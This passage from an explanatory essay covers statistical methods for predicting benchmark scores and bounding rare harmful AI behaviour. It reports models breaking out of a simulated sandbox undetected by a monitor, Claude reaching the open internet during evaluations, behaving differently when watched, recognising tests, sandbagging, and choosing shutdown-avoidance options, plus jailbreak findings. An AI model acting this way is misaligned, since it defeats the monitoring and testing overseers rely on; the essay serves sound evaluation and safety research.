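Here μ is the overall level, a_m is high for strong models, and c_b is high for easy benchmarks. The last two terms give each model two more numbers, u_m1 and u_m2, and each benchmark two weights for them, which is why the method is called rank-2 completion. BenchPress holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed while it fits the models' numbers by least squares, then does the reverse, and repeats. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid scores at random, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 points.

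In a harder test on 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, BenchPress used only a few of each model's scores and the scores of models released before it.

| Scores revealed | Median error over the 27 models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 points |
| 5 | 4.83 points |
| 10 | 2.57 points |

The last figure overstates the accuracy of the predictions because it counts each revealed score as an error of zero. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores in the table. With ten of them revealed, its reported median error of 0.5 points is the smallest of the 11 errors on hidden scores. For a model with 34 scores, which is typical of the 27 models, the reported median with ten revealed is roughly the 30th percentile of the errors on hidden scores. The distortion is smaller with five revealed, when the reported median is about the 43rd percentile.

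BenchPress also depends on having scores from similar models. Its errors grew when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the models most correlated with the target. They also predicted the newest third of models better from the middle third than from the oldest. If a model differs sharply from recent ones, its other scores would therefore be hard to predict even when several are known.

For the intervals, a small neural network estimates a risk r for each prediction ŝ from how much different prediction methods disagree and how much related data the table contains. The method then ranks the scaled errors |ŝ − s|/r on other hidden scores s, as in conformal prediction with a varying margin. The intervals are 19.6 points wide at 80% coverage, 27.0 at 90% and 35.4 at 95%. A 90% interval extends 13.5 points on either side of the prediction, about three times the median error.

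In a separate experiment on 23 benchmarks, the 80% intervals contained between 79.8% and 80.0% of hidden scores. The hidden and calibration scores came from the same table, and both groups included older and newer models. For the 27 later models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos report errors but not how often the intervals contained the true score. The measured coverage therefore applies to missing scores in an existing table, and coverage for new releases could be lower.

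The 27 models allow a rough bound on the next model's median error. With five scores revealed, their median errors range from 2.9 to 7.5 points, and the second largest is 7.2. If the next model's median error is exchangeable with these, it will be at most 7.2 points with probability at least 26/28, or 93%. Exchangeability is more plausible for errors than for scores because the errors have not risen over time. Their median is 5.6 points for the first 13 models and 4.7 for the last 14. This bound covers only the model's median error, so many of its individual scores could be much further from the predictions.

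### Intervals from a full statistical model

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, take a different approach and describe how scores arise. Each model has four hidden skills, linked to mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning. A model's skills are

θ = α + βᵀx,

where x contains the logarithms of its size and amount of training data and their product, and α is an effect shared by its whole family. A benchmark score follows a beta distribution, whose mean is a sigmoid function of a weighted sum of the skills. The family effects follow a normal distribution.

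To get an interval for an untested model, the method simulates its score many times. Each time, it draws plausible values for the statistical model's parameters, then a family effect consistent with the scores of tested models in the same family, and finally a score. The prediction interval is the middle 95% of the simulated scores.

Cai, Cui and colleagues fitted this to 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. They then predicted the scores of about ten held-out models, such as Llama 3 70B, whose smaller versions were in the data. Nearly all the intervals contained the observed score. The intervals were narrow on most benchmarks but wide on GPQA and on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, where scores do not rise consistently with model size. The held-out models belong to only six series, and results within a series are related, so the test is too small to distinguish 95% coverage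 from, say, 88%.

Unlike a conformal interval, this interval is justified for a model larger than any other in its family, because the assumed equations connect that model to the smaller ones. However, its coverage depends on those equations. The theory behind it requires the number of families to grow and the beta and normal distributions to be correct. Cai, Cui and colleagues describe the families as a working grouping, not as a random sample of all possible families, so the 95% is a probability under the fitted statistical model.

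The equations also contain no release date, so every family effect comes from the same normal distribution, whether the family is from 2022 or 2025. If newer families get higher scores from the same size and data, the intervals for a completely new family will tend to be too low. The scores of smaller siblings reduce this problem, which is one reason the test on held-out siblings is easier than predicting a new generation.

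### What an interval predictor model would guarantee

None of these studies fits an interval predictor model, although the calculation would be simple. To get an upper limit on scores at each level of compute, an evaluator could convert the scores to logits and find the lowest straight line that no model exceeds:

minimise the average of a + bz_i, subject to ln(y_i/(1 − y_i)) ≤ a + bz_i for every model i.

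The line becomes a sigmoid when converted back to the scale from 0 to 1. The conversion preserves order, so a score lies below the sigmoid exactly when its logit lies below the line. There are two unknowns, a and b, so the average probability that a new model exceeds the limit is at most 2/(N + 1).

The bound depends on what counts as one of the N data points. If the 1,115 leaderboard models from early 2025 were independent draws, the bound would be 2/1,116, or about 0.2%. But they descend from 17 base models, so it is safer to treat each base model as one scenario, with the constraint that all its derivatives stay below the line. The bound is then 2/18, or 11%, on average, and about 33% with 99% confidence. Reducing the average bound to 2% would take 99 base models.

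A single outlier such as the 48% MATH score would push the line up. The evaluator could avoid this by applying the constraint only to the 98th percentile of each base model's derivatives. All derivatives of a base model have the same z, so each base model still contributes one linear constraint. The 11% bound therefore still holds, but it now applies to the chance that a new base model's 98th percentile exceeds the line.

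In either version, the new base model must come from the same population as the 17, namely downloadable models popular enough in early 2025 to have at least ten derivatives on the leaderboard. The guarantee does not cover the next quarter's base models or proprietary ones. The formula also returns a limit for a model with ten times more compute than any of the 17, but no theorem supports that limit.

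To get a guarantee about the next quarter, the evaluator would have to treat each quarter as one sample, and the quarters would have to be exchangeable. If the evaluator ranks one error per quarter, 90% coverage requires at least nine quarters of data and 98% requires at least 49, or more than 12 years. The evaluator could instead adjust the limit after each release with Gibbs and Candès's method, but that controls only the long-run share of misses and gives no guarantee for the next model.

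## Bounding rare and harmful behaviour

A 90% interval can miss on one task in ten, but some failures are so serious that one in a hundred thousand is too many. Suppose the agent could email a client's confidential file to an outsider but never did so on the 500 benchmark tasks. The evaluator wants to know how high the true leak rate could still be.

### What a clean record shows

If the agent leaks a file on a share p of tasks, and the tasks are independent draws, the probability of n tasks without a leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator looks for the rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

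(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system's true failure rate is 3/n or higher, it has at most a 5% chance of completing n independently drawn tasks without a failure. An evaluator who reports "below 3/n" only after a clean record therefore has at most a 5% chance of making a false claim, whatever the true rate. For 500 tasks the limit is 0.6%. The probability of a clean record at true rate p, (1 − p)^n, is the scenario approach's binomial tail with d = 1.

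Showing that the leak rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a leak. Hoeffding's inequality would require 15 billion, because it doesn't take into account the low variance of rare events. A single leak in 300,000 trials raises the upper bound to 1.6 in 100,000. If the developer then fixes the cause, the trial count restarts from zero.

The trials must also be separate tasks, since repeated runs of the same 500 add little evidence about others.

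Analysing the same trials more cleverly would not help much. In *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, Birbil and Chi (2026) prove that any method based on independent draws needs a number of samples inversely proportional to the failure rate. By their formula, distinguishing a rate of 1 in 100,000 from zero with 95% reliability takes at least 115,000 samples. They avoid sampling for systems in which a linear prediction feeds a linear program. If the input errors follow a normal distribution, the failure rate near a given input depends on the distance to the boundary where failures begin, and one run of the optimiser is enough to calculate it. Nobody knows where that boundary lies for an agent built on a language model.

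A clean record also depends on failures being noticed. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers tests in which another AI system watches a model's actions. A Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures for a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. Researchers told the model to break out of a weak simulated sandbox. It refused in 64% of runs, but 45% of its attempts succeeded without an alarm, so the monitor flagged at most 55% of them. If a monitor caught 55% of leaks, 300,000 trials without an alarm would put the upper limit on the leak rate at 1.8 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

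Anthropic faced the same difficulty when it searched for more incidents like the four in which Claude had reached the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations. It used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. But a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, so finding them is weak evidence that the search would catch unknown incidents. All four also came from evaluations built by one partner, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open, so they are closer to one independent failure than to four.

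### From one query to a whole deployment

If each query has a failure probability of p, the chance of at least one failure in N independent queries is

1 − (1 − p)^N,

which is never more than Np. The next table gives the chance of a failure if the true rate is exactly at the limit that a clean record allows.

| Clean trials | Limit on the rate | At least one failure in 10,000 queries | At least one failure in 1 million queries |
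|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% | almost certain |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | almost certain |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% |

To keep the chance of any failure below 1%, the evaluator needs about 300 clean trials for every future query. If the agent handles 100 tasks a week, its record of 500 benchmark tasks without a leak is compatible with 31 leaks a year.

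A shift between benchmark and deployment makes rare behaviour harder to bound. If any input may be up to four times as frequent in deployment, keeping the deployment rate below 1 in 100,000 requires a benchmark rate below 1 in 400,000. Showing that takes 1.2 million trials in which the behaviour never occurs. This is a large number, but the allowance for shift at least shrinks with the benchmark rate, because the density ratio multiplies that rate.

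A bound based on the total variation distance adds that distance to the benchmark rate, so the bound can never be smaller than the distance. With a distance of 0.001, even a true benchmark rate of zero guarantees only that the deployment rate is at most 0.001, which is 100 times the target of 0.00001. The deployment rate could reach 0.001 if, for example, one deployment task in a thousand involved a new email program in which the agent always picked the wrong recipient.

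Kullback–Leibler divergence is also too coarse for rare failures. With a radius of 0.001, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000 on the benchmark could rise to about 1 in 4,400 in deployment.

The evaluator also cannot easily confirm that a multiplicative limit applies. If one deployment query in 100,000 is of a kind missing from the benchmark, those queries alone can use up the whole allowance. The evaluator would need about 300,000 deployment queries to find out whether such queries exist.

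### Forecasting from the worst queries seen

Marking each trial as clean or failed discards information about how close the clean trials came to failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost always pass a single trial, but the evaluator can detect the risk by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

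The method extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities. Each elicitation probability p becomes a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, allows three limiting shapes for the tail of a distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel shape. For high scores, the logarithm of the share S(ψ) of queries that score above ψ then falls in a straight line:

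ln S(ψ) = b − aψ.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) = 1/n and solving gives

−ln Q(n) = e^(−b/a) × n^(−1/a),

so −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold step in rarity, it reaches about 1.8 after two steps, so one query in 100,000 should have an elicitation probability above 1.7%. This forecast is sensitive to the few queries it is based on. If the second figure were 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%.

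Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, used between 100 and 1,000 of them to make forecasts, and checked the forecasts on much larger sets. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test results instead of only the tail. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

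| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold that no more than a handful reach | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50, although 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten. The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the log-normal forecasts were too low 72% of the time. On the second measure, the log-normal error increased as the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, because more data cannot correct a tail with the wrong shape.

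The third measure can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting harmful instructions, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Their forecasts of how often a prompt would lead the model to choose such an option were wrong by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the log-normal method.

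These results support the method as a forecast, but it is no longer distribution-free. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model comply, while all other queries follow the straight line. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing the phrase. The ten highest scores, and therefore the forecast, would then be the same as if the phrase had no effect.

The same data support a distribution-free claim, but a much weaker one. With 95% confidence, at most 3/n of all queries have an elicitation probability above p_max, the highest among the n test queries. The overall failure rate is therefore at most p_max + 3/n. With 1,000 test queries, this bound cannot fall below 0.3%, however many answers the evaluator samples for each query.

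The tests also kept the distribution of queries fixed and covered deployments only up to about a thousand times the size of the evaluation. For larger deployments, Jones and colleagues suggest forecasting from past queries or a small beta test, and updating the forecast as real queries come in.

### Users who look for failures

Some users try to make the agent misbehave and choose their inputs after seeing how it responds, so no fixed deployment distribution describes those inputs. Suppose one prompt in ten million makes the agent send out confidential files. A test of 300,000 random prompts has a 97% chance of missing it, and ordinary users will seldom type it. Once someone posts it online, anyone can use it, and its density ratio may be in the millions.

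Someone with no skill can still cause a rare failure by sending enough prompts. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, random prompts have an even chance of causing at least one failure after about 69,000 attempts, which a script can make automatically. A person who learns from each refusal will usually need far fewer.

A more meaningful measure for such users is the effort a successful attack takes. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers could still bypass every system they tested in some way.

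Such figures reflect the skills and tools of one team. To turn them into a guarantee, an evaluator would have to sample attackers, and the next attacker would have to be exchangeable with those sampled. Exchangeability is as doubtful for attackers as it is for successive models, because attackers share methods and improve.

The evaluator can also search for failures with an optimiser instead of drawing prompts at random. As Jones and colleagues point out, this may find failures too rare to matter in normal use and miss others. An unsuccessful search doesn't bound what a different search would find, though any failure it does find proves that an attack exists.

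### Models that recognise tests

The model itself can also cause a shift. If it can tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave differently in the two.

凤凰网科技 reports that in nearly every run of one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Showing that this suspicion changed its behaviour requires comparing runs with and without it, since a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would.

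Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment of this kind by Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues. They gave ten language models everyday dilemmas and a rule that required setting aside a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by an average of about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. Perceived oversight can therefore change behaviour, but most of the models were older and the researchers told them about the monitoring outright. The comparison was feasible because the behaviour was common. A failure with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would probably not appear in a few thousand runs of each condition.

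The density ratio shows how much evaluation awareness could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, and that it is unsuspecting in 5% of test runs and 80% of deployment runs. Unsuspecting runs are then 16 times as common in deployment, so showing that the misbehaviour rate in deployment is below 1 in 100,000 would take 4.8 million test runs without misbehaviour instead of 300,000. If the model were equally suspicious in both settings, the ratio would be 1 and 300,000 runs would be enough, however often it suspected a test.

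At the other extreme, the model distinguishes tests from real use without error. The total variation distance between test and deployment is then 1 and the density ratio is infinite. Reweighting cannot help because no test run shows how the model behaves when it classifies its input as real use. A model that is always harmless would produce the same test records as one that is harmless only in tests.

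Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that models may recognise an evaluation without saying so in their reasoning. Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test may therefore miss some in which it recognises one. For this reason, Apollo argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings. They could then steer the model, for example by altering its internal activations to suppress any sign that it recognises a test, but the steered model would differ slightly from the deployed one.

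A clean test result is informative only to the extent that the test would have caught a bad model, as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes about pre-deployment assessments. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has dangerous hidden aims. A clean result lowers that chance to 0.1% if the tests would expose such a model 95% of the time, but only to 1.8% if they would expose it 10% of the time.

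Developers and evaluators are trying to make tests harder for models to recognise as tests. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for sabotage of safety research by four models doing simulated work at an AI lab. They separately examined whether the models could distinguish evaluation from deployment. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic bases some scenarios on transcripts of real internal use.

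A scenario based on a real transcript is still a simulation, and the model may detect this from a missing colleague or an unlikely file. Grading a random sample of actual use avoids this problem because the model's inputs come from deployment itself. However, any harm in the sample has already happened, and the evaluator still depends on a monitor to detect it.

### Low risk because of limited capability

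If behavioural tests cannot rule out hidden aims, a developer can argue instead that the model is unable to do much damage unnoticed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims both that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely across its models' behaviour and that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

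METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

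Unlike a statistical bound, a judgement of this kind gives no failure rate. It also needs no assumption about how often the model would try to cause harm, because a model that cannot carry out an attack cannot cause harm through that attack, whatever its aims. But a model might deliberately underperform on capability tests (sandbagging), and the evaluator would then underestimate what it can do.

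The argument also weakens as models improve. Anthropic's list of limitations includes sudden changes in capabilities and behaviour as models grow. The main reason for METR's agreement might not apply to a more capable successor, even if it passed the same behavioural tests.
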